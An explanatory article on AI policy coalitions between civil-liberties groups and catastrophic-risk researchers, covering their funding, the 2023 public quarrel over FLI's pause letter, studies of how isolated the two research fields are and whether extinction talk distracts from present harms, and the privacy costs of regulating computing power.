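# Coalitions between civil-liberties advocates and catastrophic-risk researchers on AI policy

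## Who the two communities are and what each wants from government

Two communities of advocates have pressed governments to limit artificial intelligence, for different reasons. Civil-liberties groups, such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), defend privacy, free expression and due process against state and corporate power. The catastrophic-risk community consists of researchers and advocates who work on AI harms as severe as mass death, loss of human control or human extinction. Many civil-liberties groups also belong to a wider present-harms community, which works on harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. In 2023, members of that wider community quarrelled publicly with the catastrophic-risk community about which dangers deserved attention.

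Since 2025 the two communities have often campaigned together, mostly to stop something. Both fear concentrated power, where a few companies, officials or states control AI, and through it people, with weak checks on what they do. It is much less clear that this shared fear is enough for them to agree on a remedy as well as an opponent.

### The civil-liberties side

The ACLU is the oldest of these organisations and by far the richest. It began in 1920 in response to the Palmer Raids, in which, by the ACLU's account, the government arrested thousands of supposed radicals without warrants. It consists of two legal entities, the Union, which lobbies legislatures, and the ACLU Foundation, which litigates and educates the public. Together they took in $554.6 million in the year to March 2025, about four-fifths of it in grants and contributions, according to the ACLU's *Annual Report 2025* (2025).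 The ACLU takes no government money. AI is a small part of its work. The annual report has chapters on subjects including free speech, immigration, voting and disability rights, but none on AI.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) bring the same concerns to digital technology. Their funding sources differ considerably. EFF was founded in 1990, and its *2025 Annual Report* (2025) calls it "the leading nonprofit organization defending civil liberties in the digital world". According to EFF's fundraising team, individuals supply about 60% of its revenue, and people who gave less than $1,000 supply a quarter of the total.

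EPIC, founded in 1994, works to "secure the fundamental right to privacy in the digital age". It refuses corporate and government support, and its funders include the Ford and Heising-Simons foundations. About 45% of the $3.0 million it took in during 2024 came from lawsuits in which courts awarded money to privacy groups, according to EPIC's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). One of the cases on EPIC's list concerned Google's Street View cars.

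CDT also began in 1994, and it does take company money. According to CDT's *Financials*, corporations supplied 24% of its $10.5 million income in 2024 and foundations supplied 56%. Google and Meta each gave at least $500,000, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave smaller sums. CDT says its donors have no control over its work. Its purpose is to advance "civil rights and civil liberties in the digital age", according to the Packard Foundation's *Center for Democracy and Technology*, which records two grants to CDT worth $1.95 million.

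The Brennan Center for Justice, which opened at New York University's law school in 1995, approaches AI from a background in constitutional law. It "works to build an America that is democratic, just, and free", and spent much of 2025 on elections and the limits of presidential power. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, it has 40,000 donors and accepts no funding from government or the university.

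The AI Now Institute, which started in 2017, is better described as a present-harms organisation than a civil-liberties group. It studies the AI industry more than the state, and it wants policy to turn away from "consolidation of power in very few companies", among other things. It refuses money from the companies whose products it examines. In June 2024 InfluenceWatch, a conservative monitor of nonprofits, listed AI Now's funders as the Open Society, Ford and Mozilla foundations, Omidyar Network and Luminate. The Ford Foundation also supports EFF, EPIC and CDT, so at least four of these six organisations have had a large donor in common.

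### The catastrophic-risk side

The catastrophic-risk organisations are younger, and much of their money comes from people who made fortunes in technology. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014. FLI describes its mission as steering transformative technology towards benefiting life and away from extreme, large-scale risks. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it tokens worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang started in San Francisco in 2022, aims to reduce what it calls societal-scale risks from AI. It has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), which mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook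 co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

Encode, by contrast, began with a present-harms cause. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020 as a high-school student, under the name Encode Justice, to fight a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. Encode has since moved much of its effort to laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The Secure AI Project, which Nick Beckstead and Thomas Woodside co-founded, is newer and has a narrower focus. It works mainly on state bills that would require those companies to publish and follow safety plans.

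Money is one reason people in the present-harms community distrust these organisations. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, cite a 2023 estimate that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research. They also point out that one of Open Philanthropy's fellowships placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. The placement is a channel of influence, though it does not show that the adviser changed any policy. The $336 million is harder to interpret, because the ACLU raised more than that in a single year, though mostly for work unrelated to AI, while EPIC would need over a century to raise it at its 2024 revenue.

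### A rule for classifying organisations

Sorting everyone into two camps is still crude. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, call the picture a caricature. The researchers they describe disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control, and they also differ in values. Some want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while others put those who bear the heaviest burdens first. Yet both groups think that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and both support many of the same policy proposals. Opinion on other matters, such as whether openly released models are dangerous, does not divide neatly into two camps.

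An organisation is therefore better classified by its regular work than by its beliefs or its funders. CDT, for example, takes money from OpenAI and Anthropic without being an arm of either. An organisation belongs to the community whose harms its mission and regular programme mainly address, whatever it has said about a particular bill. If its programme covers both kinds of harm, or is mainly about something else, it belongs to neither. A letter counts as cooperation between the two communities only if at least one organisation from each has signed it.

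Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group led by the former congressman Brad Carson, falls between the two communities because it lobbies on both frontier models and everyday harms such as deepfakes. Public Citizen, which Ralph Nader founded in 1971, is a consumer organisation whose AI work is mostly about corporate accountability. Demand Progress is closer to the civil-liberties side because it campaigns against warrantless surveillance, but it does so as part of a broad progressive programme that also covers monopolies and corporate influence on government. All three are useful brokers because they don't fit neatly into either community, but their presence on a list of supporters is weak evidence of whether the ACLU and FLI agree. Encode is counted here on the catastrophic-risk side because of its recent work on frontier developers, though its work in 2020 would have placed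 it on the civil-liberties side.

### Civil liberties, civil rights and the causes around them

People often use "civil liberties" to cover several causes that don't always go together. When the philanthropic organisation Luminate funded AI Now's early work, it described the institute's subjects in *The AI Now Institute* as rights and liberties, labour and automation, bias and inclusion, and safety and critical infrastructure. These problems call for different things from government.

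Civil liberties limit power over the individual. For example, the police need a warrant, and the state may not punish speech. Civil rights guarantee equal treatment and often require the state to step in, for instance against a landlord who discriminates. The ACLU has long worked on both. It joined the legal campaign against school segregation that led to *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954, and in 1978 it defended a Nazi group's right to march through Skokie, an Illinois suburb where many Holocaust survivors lived. Consumer protection gives people claims against companies that sell to them or handle their data. Labour advocates focus on jobs, pay and working conditions.

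One case can involve both civil rights and consumer protection. EPIC and the National Association of Consumer Advocates sued the tenant-screening company RentGrow over errors and biases in its automated reports. Biased screening is a civil-rights problem, but they sued under a consumer-protection statute.

Civil-liberties groups' different causes can also lead them to disagree about remedies, even when no catastrophic-risk group is involved. In the Supreme Court case *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the ACLU challenged a Texas law restricting access to online content because it limited what adults could lawfully see. EPIC filed a brief supporting neither party. It worried that a sweeping ruling could endanger other laws on children's safety and privacy, and asked the court to look closely at the facts and the particular statute.

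Coalitions on AI therefore tend to combine some of these causes and leave others out. In July 2025 the AI Now Institute announced the People's AI Action Plan, a statement by more than 90 organisations opposing the Trump administration's AI agenda. EPIC and CDT joined, as did the Service Employees International Union, the Consumer Federation of America and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The ACLU, EFF and the Brennan Center were not on the list. FLI, CAIS, Encode and the Secure AI Project were also missing, so the alliance did not span the two communities.

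### What each side asks of the state

Bristow and colleagues identify differences in views of risk, values, academic culture and the responsibility of developers. They do not include attitudes to the state, which probably matter most for lawmaking. Civil-liberties groups usually want to limit what the state may see and do. The ACLU began with a protest against mass arrests. EPIC's early campaigns included a petition against the Clipper Chip, a National Security Agency encryption design that would have let the government unlock private calls. Catastrophic-risk groups, by contrast, often want the state to know more about AI developers and to be able to stop them. FLI's open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a pause if the laboratories did not quickly agree to one.

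These demands are often compatible, because protecting people from scrutiny does not rule out scrutinising companies. Civil-liberties groups can support regulation. EPIC's *About Us* page calls for "transparency, oversight, and accountability for both commercial and government uses of AI", and in 2024 EPIC asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI. The demands conflict when a rule requires companies to collect information about their customers, or when the power to stop a dangerous model is broad enough for an official to use against a company for some other reason. The Brennan Center has particular reason to worry about such broad powers. It counted nine national emergencies that President Trump declared in 2025 alone, and spent the year arguing in court that he was abusing emergency powers.

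| Area | Civil-liberties groups usually want | Catastrophic-risk groups usually want | Likely point of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Warrants, and less collection of personal data | Ability to detect dangerous uses of AI; often no position on surveillance law itself | Monitoring of what users ask AI systems to do |
| Computing power | Privacy for people and businesses that rent it | Records of large chip stocks and training runs; identity checks on major cloud customers | Government access to customer records |
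| Oversight of companies | Enforceable rights for affected people, with limits on official discretion | Safety tests, incident reports and a power to delay or stop a model | Secret or emergency powers; effects on speech |

These are tendencies, and individual organisations depart from them. The disagreement in the middle row is probably the hardest to resolve through careful drafting, because a regulator cannot know who is training a large model without learning something about who is renting the chips.

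The two sides also have to decide which level of government should act. Congress can preempt, or displace, state laws on the same matter because the US Constitution ranks valid federal law above state law. The 2025 moratorium, for example, would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. The ACLU calls federal law "the floor—not the ceiling" for many rights, and a preemptive law can prevent states from adding stronger protections. Catastrophic-risk groups may weigh preemption differently, since a strong federal regulator could be worth some loss of state power.

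### Four grades of cooperation

Groups on the same side of a bill may be cooperating closely or not at all. The weakest form of alignment is *separate opposition*, where each community objects to the bill for its own reasons and the organisations may never have spoken to one another. The evidence for it is separate letters, testimony, or entries in the list of opponents that legislative staff compile.

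In a *joint letter*, organisations sign one public text addressed to lawmakers. This shows that they were in contact and agreed on a minimum of wording, but a signature is weak evidence of anything more. Signing takes little effort, and an organiser can often attract names by leaving out whatever the signatories would dispute. The People's AI Action Plan, for example, left concrete policies to the separate work of its members, whom the organisers described as "differing across issue areas and sectors". Google and Meta were among CDT's largest donors when it joined a complaint about technology lobbyists writing the rules for AI. That may be a sign of CDT's independence, or of how little the signature committed it to. A missing name is also weak evidence, because an organisation may have stayed away on principle or never received the invitation.

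*Shared drafting or sponsorship* requires the partners to agree on and defend specific wording, which is much harder than sharing a complaint. Evidence includes a jointly published text, a court brief filed by both, or a legislative record naming both as sponsors. In 2024 EPIC and Consumer Reports published a model State Data Privacy Act based on a Connecticut law that industry often recommends to other states. EPIC thought that law had far too many loopholes, but many legislators wanted to start from it, so the partners produced what EPIC calls a compromise bill. The Brennan Center has worked similarly with the libertarian Cato Institute in a challenge to deportations under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798.

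The strongest grade is *costly support*, where one side gives something up for the other's priority. A catastrophic-risk group might oppose a safety bill it otherwise likes because the bill would expand surveillance, or a civil-liberties group might accept a reporting duty it would normally fight. Showing this requires the organisation's earlier position, its later one, and evidence of a sacrifice, such as an abandoned amendment, an angry ally or a lost donor. The ACLU lost many members over Skokie, but it was defending a principle of its own rather than a partner's cause.

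## Calls for cooperation and the public quarrel of 2023

Academics discussed the divide between the two communities years before it became a public quarrel. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, called on researchers to bridge "near-term" and "long-term" concerns about AI. Near-term concerns included biased algorithms and facial recognition, and long-term ones included machines that match or exceed human intelligence. A year later Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone questioned the labels themselves. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) summarises their objection, which is that opinions fall along a spectrum on each of several points, including how capable the AI systems in question are, what impact they have, and how certain and how extreme that impact is. For example, someone who fears extreme harm from existing systems fits neither label.

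Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, tried to connect the two concerns by arguing that the social and political damage AI does now can worsen other threats to humanity's survival. They did not estimate by how much. Their argument gives catastrophic-risk researchers a reason to care about present harms. People who work on discrimination may not welcome it, because this reasoning makes harm to today's victims matter partly because of what it might lead to.

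### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that the two groups work together on particular policies and leave their deeper disagreements unsettled. They borrowed the term *incompletely theorized agreement* from constitutional law to describe cases where people agree on a policy but disagree about the reasons for it.

Their argument starts from the assumption that policymakers listen more to experts who present a united front, and that a community that quarrels in public may come to look like a set of interest groups. They give three historical examples. In 2003 a public dispute between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced nanotechnology to a caricature, and the field missed a chance to promote responsible development. Biologists did better in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California and set shared standards for recombinant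 DNA research. Natural and social scientists who jointly opposed anti-ballistic missile systems helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such systems.

The three examples are at most suggestive. Stix and Maas say only that fragmentation "may have contributed" to nanotechnology's troubles. In their account, none of the examples involved allies who saw each other's remedies as dangerous, which is the harder problem for civil-liberties and catastrophic-risk groups.

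Stix and Maas then ask which disagreements hinder cooperation. Some concern evidence, such as how probable a harm must be before it justifies action, and whether the failures of today's systems are small-scale demonstrations of what more advanced ones might do. Others are practical. Someone who expects today's problems to have no lasting effects may see little point in working on them, and someone who expects future AI to be nothing like today's may think it too early to make policy for it. Stix and Maas believe people often overstate these differences. They expect surveillance and automation to become more disruptive as AI improves, so they think a society that handles them badly now will be more vulnerable later. They say much less about conflicts of values.

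Stix and Maas argue that an incompletely theorized agreement is worth trying when a disagreement is intractable and the parties share an urgent practical problem. A disagreement is intractable if nobody can settle it soon, or if there is too little time to reason it through. The parties look for a specific policy that each can support for its own reasons, and adopt it without settling the underlying argument. Stix and Maas credit such agreements with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

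They suggest four areas where the approach could work:

- norms for publishing research that others could misuse
- international limits on military AI, where FLI was already part of a mixed coalition
- protection of public debate against AI-made disinformation
- rules against hidden manipulation and surveillance

The last of these is closest to the campaigns of 2025 and 2026. A privacy advocate might support such rules because companies and officials already use personal data to steer people's behaviour, while someone with a long-term outlook might support them for fear that one generation could use the same tools to impose its values on all later ones.

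Stix and Maas also describe how such an agreement could fail. Since the parties never examine where their reasons diverge, they may not foresee which question will split them. They may settle on one policy too early, when a longer conversation would have led both to prefer another. Or they may agree only on a vague principle, such as responsible AI development, which hides the disagreement without producing a rule. Stix and Maas call this last outcome "a worst-of-both-worlds scenario" and advise keeping any agreement close to concrete policies.

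That's good advice, but an incompletely theorized agreement, which lets people set aside disputes about why to do something, is much less useful when they disagree about what to do. If one group wants cloud companies to identify their customers and another regards that as surveillance, they still have to find a version of the rule that both can accept.

### The pause letter and its critics

The quarrel became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling for a six-month halt to the largest training runs. It had 27,565 signatures by early May. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had called for cooperation four years earlier. Marc Rotenberg, a former head of EPIC, also signed, so support for the letter did not split strictly by community.

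Besides the pause, FLI called for dedicated AI regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify AI-made content, independent audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. It said that decisions about such technology "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

FLI cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on large language models, to support its claim that advanced AI poses profound risks. The title refers to the view that such a model strings words together by probability, without understanding them. The same footnote cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a founding text of the catastrophic-risk community.

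Its authors objected within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) said FLI's good proposals, such as watermarking, were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". They accused FLI of longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future, and called this philosophy a dangerous ideology that ignores people AI systems already hurt. They also thought that talk of "digital minds" misplaces responsibility, because people who imagine that a machine acts for itself may forget to hold its builders to account.

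Gebru and colleagues said FLI had left out three continuing harms: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. This was partly unfair, because FLI had asked whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth" and had complained about concentrated power in its line about unelected tech leaders. But it had written nothing about the workers who label data or filter disturbing outputs, or the people whose work companies take to train their models.

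The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied the same day in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). It called harms such as discrimination, misinformation, damage to labour and the concentration of economic power "deeply concerning", and said it had supported the EU's AI Act and other measures against them. It acknowledged that it might be wrong about how soon machines would rival people at almost any task, but thought the consequences too serious to ignore if it was right.

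In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, made the more practical objection that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". FLI answered that the computation used in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. Computing power was thus part of the catastrophic-risk community's proposed remedy from the start.

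### From extinction to Bletchley Park

On 30 May 2023 CAIS published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The statement was easy to sign because it named no policy, but it was also the kind of general principle that Stix and Maas had warned against. The company leaders' signatures gave critics a new reason to be suspicious.

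The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, focusing on the most advanced models. A small group of civil-society participants issued a joint statement there, the AI Now Institute's *Civil society summit attendees urge prioritizing regulation to address well established harms*. They asked governments to enforce existing laws, require independent testing and give regulators power to impose sanctions. They wrote that companies "cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework", and warned that treating a narrow part of the industry as the main authority on AI would concentrate power further.

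Unlike Gebru and colleagues, these signatories did not dismiss future dangers. They argued that society would be unprepared for them without laws and institutions able to deal with present problems. CDT and the AI Now Institute signed, as did the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. The statement therefore counts as cooperation between the two communities, although it was only a joint letter and had just one signatory from the catastrophic-risk side.

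The remedies in the three texts overlapped more than their tone suggests.

| Remedy | FLI's pause letter | Reply by Gebru and colleagues | Summit statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in training the largest models | Yes | No | No |
| Tracking of large pools of computing power | Yes | No | No |
| Regulators with new powers | Yes | Regulation, but no specific body | Yes |
| Independent audits or testing | Yes | No | Yes |
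| Developers answerable for harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ways to identify AI-made content | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disclosure of training data | No | Yes, by developers | Access for independent evaluators |

All three groups wanted developers to be accountable for harm, and two wanted independent checks and stronger regulators. Only FLI asked for a pause or for tracking of computing power. A "No" in the table means that a text did not include the demand, not necessarily that its signatories opposed it.

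### What each side held against the other

Critics of the catastrophic-risk community most often complained that talk of extinction diverted limited attention, money and talent from people whom AI was already harming. Bristow and colleagues recount that critics felt the community had "hijacked" the conversation by recruiting students and placing sympathetic people in influential jobs.

A second complaint was that talk of extinction serves AI companies' interests. It makes a company's product look powerful, which helps attract investors and staff. It can encourage burdensome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and it may draw regulators away from copyright and surveillance, where the company could be liable now. All of this could be true even if the people who worry about extinction are sincere. According to Bristow and colleagues, some critics mainly wanted those people to admit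 that their warnings help the companies, whether or not the warnings are correct.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break these complaints into separate claims and find several of them weak. ChatGPT's success could explain the surges in both investment and fear. Even if the fear did cause some of the investment, more investment would not necessarily mean less attention to present harms. They accept that warnings could distract from present harms if they are very abstract, concern only systems that do not yet exist, and openly play down current harms. Executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could also distract from those harms. This seems a fair way to narrow the charge, since it then depends on what a particular speaker says and asks for.

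The charge of elitism was more personal. Critics described the catastrophic-risk community as mostly white, male, well-off and from elite universities, and therefore poorly placed to speak for humanity. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Gebru and colleagues wanted a say for immigrants who face automated border controls, for artists and for gig workers. Another, long-standing grievance was that some researchers had suffered professionally for raising the alarm about algorithms, often at companies that later spent heavily on catastrophic-risk concerns.

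People in the catastrophic-risk community complained in turn that critics dismissed the danger of uncontrollable AI without a sound argument, and often with insults. They argued that AI was improving unpredictably and that nobody knew how to make sure a very capable system would pursue goals compatible with human ones. Working only on present harms might then be futile, because it would not prevent a catastrophe. They also objected to critics who traced their views to eugenics, and said that the case for preventing a catastrophe did not depend on anyone's wider philosophy.

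*Big bang, low bar* puts the argument about neglect in terms of risk management: the worse a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. The essay responds to a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged readers in its headline to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The critics' best answer is that nobody has good evidence for any probability here, so we cannot decide what to do even with a low threshold. This looks like the kind of intractable disagreement that Stix and Maas had in mind, and the two sides did not have to resolve it before they could agree on audits or liability.

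### How isolated the two fields are

Commentators in 2023 often spoke of two camps that barely knew each other. Roytburg and Miller (2025) tested this claim on academic papers in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. "Safety" and "ethics" here are research fields that only roughly match the two communities of advocates.

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They classed a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its matching terms came from one list. About 9.5% were mixed. They then drew a network linking researchers who had written a paper together, keeping only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

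They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one field. The figure was 73.5% among collaborations that involved a safety researcher and 68.2% among those that involved an ethics researcher. If the purely safety and purely ethics authors had chosen partners at random, about half of their links would have stayed inside a field, so they did prefer partners from their own field. The three percentages are consistent with each other if the calculation leaves out every link to an author with a mixed record. Since 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record, the 83.1% describes the more specialised half of the researchers.

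Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields is fragile. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but their detailed results are about authors. They found that 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. When they kept the same network but shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of this dependence arises because a few people in any research network co-author with many others, so it is weak evidence of anything special about the gap between safety and ethics.

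The distance they measured between the two groups is also less stark than it first looks. Chains of at most five co-authorship links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, against 21.5% with random labels. But they connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly harder to connect with one another than with safety researchers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what papers contain instead of who wrote them. They collected 3,555 papers, half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety research, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They distinguish four ways of dealing with the other field:

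- *radical confrontation*, which tries to discredit it
- *disengagement*, which ignores its arguments
- *compartmentalized coexistence*, which acknowledges its concerns but keeps the work separate
- *critical bridging*, which sets out the disagreements and looks for joint work

The language model GPT-6 Luna scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engages with the other field and on how far it combines the concerns of both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of the papers themselves. Their agreement with the model was modest at first and became substantial after they read its explanations and revised some of their scores, so the check was not fully independent.

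This method classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the other 163, 72 showed coexistence, 59 bridging and only 32 confrontation. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, but only 1.48% of them were. The public fight of 2023 was thus not representative of the academic literature, where the two fields mostly did not engage with each other.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scoring counts any paper that says little about the other field as disengaged. A paper on how a robot copes with noisy data has no obvious reason to discuss biased hiring software. The 95.4% therefore combines deliberate avoidance with ordinary specialisation, and it doesn't show the share of each.

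The small group of engaged papers better shows where cooperation might be possible. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh coded 1,254 instances in which these papers took up a risk or a remedy, and classed 71% as endorsement, 26% as conditional acceptance and just over 1% as disagreement. Conditional or critical responses were most common on technical safeguards. One sharper disagreement was over openly released models, where safety researchers tend to worry about misuse and ethics researchers about who controls AI and who can afford it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the main disagreement there is over how much centralised control is justified. Civil-liberties groups face much the same question when a safety law would give officials more power.

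### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

The distraction claim is easier to test on the public than on institutions. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with preregistered hypotheses, run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

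Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the results. One group of participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

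The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If such headlines distract people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should fall at the same time. Those results are below. The adjusted P value accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

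| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects are positive, though only one is statistically significant. The one negative effect, a drop of 0.42 points in the second study, narrowly missed significance. A repeat of that drop would have been real evidence of distraction, but the larger third study found a small, insignificant rise. Participants in every group of that study also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Reading about extinction does not seem to make ordinary people care noticeably less about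 bias or misinformation, at least after a handful of headlines.

The critics of 2023, however, were mostly worried about regulators, funders and legislatures. A survey respondent can rate two dangers highly without having to choose between them, but a committee that spends an afternoon on one bill can't spend it on another, and a foundation has a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, makes the same distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

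The studies of academic papers do not fill that gap, because organisations can lobby together without their staff writing conference papers, and researchers can write a paper together while their employers fund opposing campaigns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that they did not examine funding or lobbying, and that these may be the main causes of confrontation. Testing the claim properly would require comparing hearings, staff time and grants before and after the spring of 2023, and estimating what would have happened without the warnings about extinction.

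Government actions in autumn 2023 give mixed support to the claim that concern about catastrophic risk distracted from present harms. President Biden's October executive order on AI covered discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of that claim. The Bletchley Park summit fits the claim better, because it emphasized frontier models and invited few civil-society groups.

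The catastrophic-risk community may also have had a practical reason to change its message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public campaigns, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot easily relate the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. A group that takes this advice will sound more like the present-harms community. Its requests to lawmakers are a better guide to whether it has also adopted that community's priorities.

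## Rules on computing power and their cost to privacy

When the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for a pause in March 2023, it also asked governments to track large pools of computing power. Researchers who worry about catastrophic risk have since developed detailed proposals for this, and US officials have tried several versions. Each version requires someone to disclose who uses powerful chips or where the chips are, and civil-liberties groups try to keep that kind of information from governments.

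### Why start with the chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made a detailed case for compute governance, which means regulating AI through the chips, data centres and cloud services needed to train and run it. Its 19 authors included staff of OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, as well as Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter. They did not all agree with every claim.

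Training a model takes data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone can copy them once they are public. Chips are physical objects, and two people can't use the same computing capacity at the same time. Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make computing power easier to regulate:

- **It is detectable.** A cluster for training a leading model holds tens of thousands of specialised chips and can use as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes.
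- **Sellers can refuse it.** Whoever holds a chip can cut off a user, and most AI developers rent their chips from a cloud company.
- **It is countable.** Regulators can count chips and measure their speed, which makes it possible to write a threshold into a rule.
- **Few firms supply it.** In early 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips.

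A government could use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI, to steer computing power towards beneficial projects, or to stop a dangerous training run. American measures so far have mostly been about seeing who has the chips and keeping them from China.

Finding a data centre is fairly easy, but a satellite picture doesn't show what the computers inside are doing. To find that out, regulators need the owner to monitor customers and report on them, which Sastry and colleagues acknowledge raises privacy concerns. They support compute governance but warn that it can "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". Almost every part of life now involves computing, so records of it can reveal a great deal about a person. Central control over chips could also help officials suppress dissent, or help large companies turn the regulator against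 their rivals.

Some of the more speculative mechanisms that Sastry and colleagues discuss would give a regulator direct power over the hardware. For example, a chip could stop working unless the regulator renewed its licence. They say this may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high, partly because hackers could take over the off switch.

They recommend that governments leave consumer devices and small-scale computing alone, collect as little information as possible, and use these controls only against harms too large to compensate for afterwards. They also want the law itself to include safeguards, such as judicial review and limits on what regulators may ask for. Much of this advice is consistent with the views of civil-liberties groups, so the dispute is mostly over whether governments will follow it.

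### The 2023 reporting threshold

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department if they were training or planning to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, because such models might help someone design a biological weapon.

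Companies had to report their training plans, the results of safety tests, and how they protected their models from theft. Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at peak speed, had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The order did not ask these companies to identify the people who used their models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty, but state legislators later used the 10²⁶ figure in their own bills.

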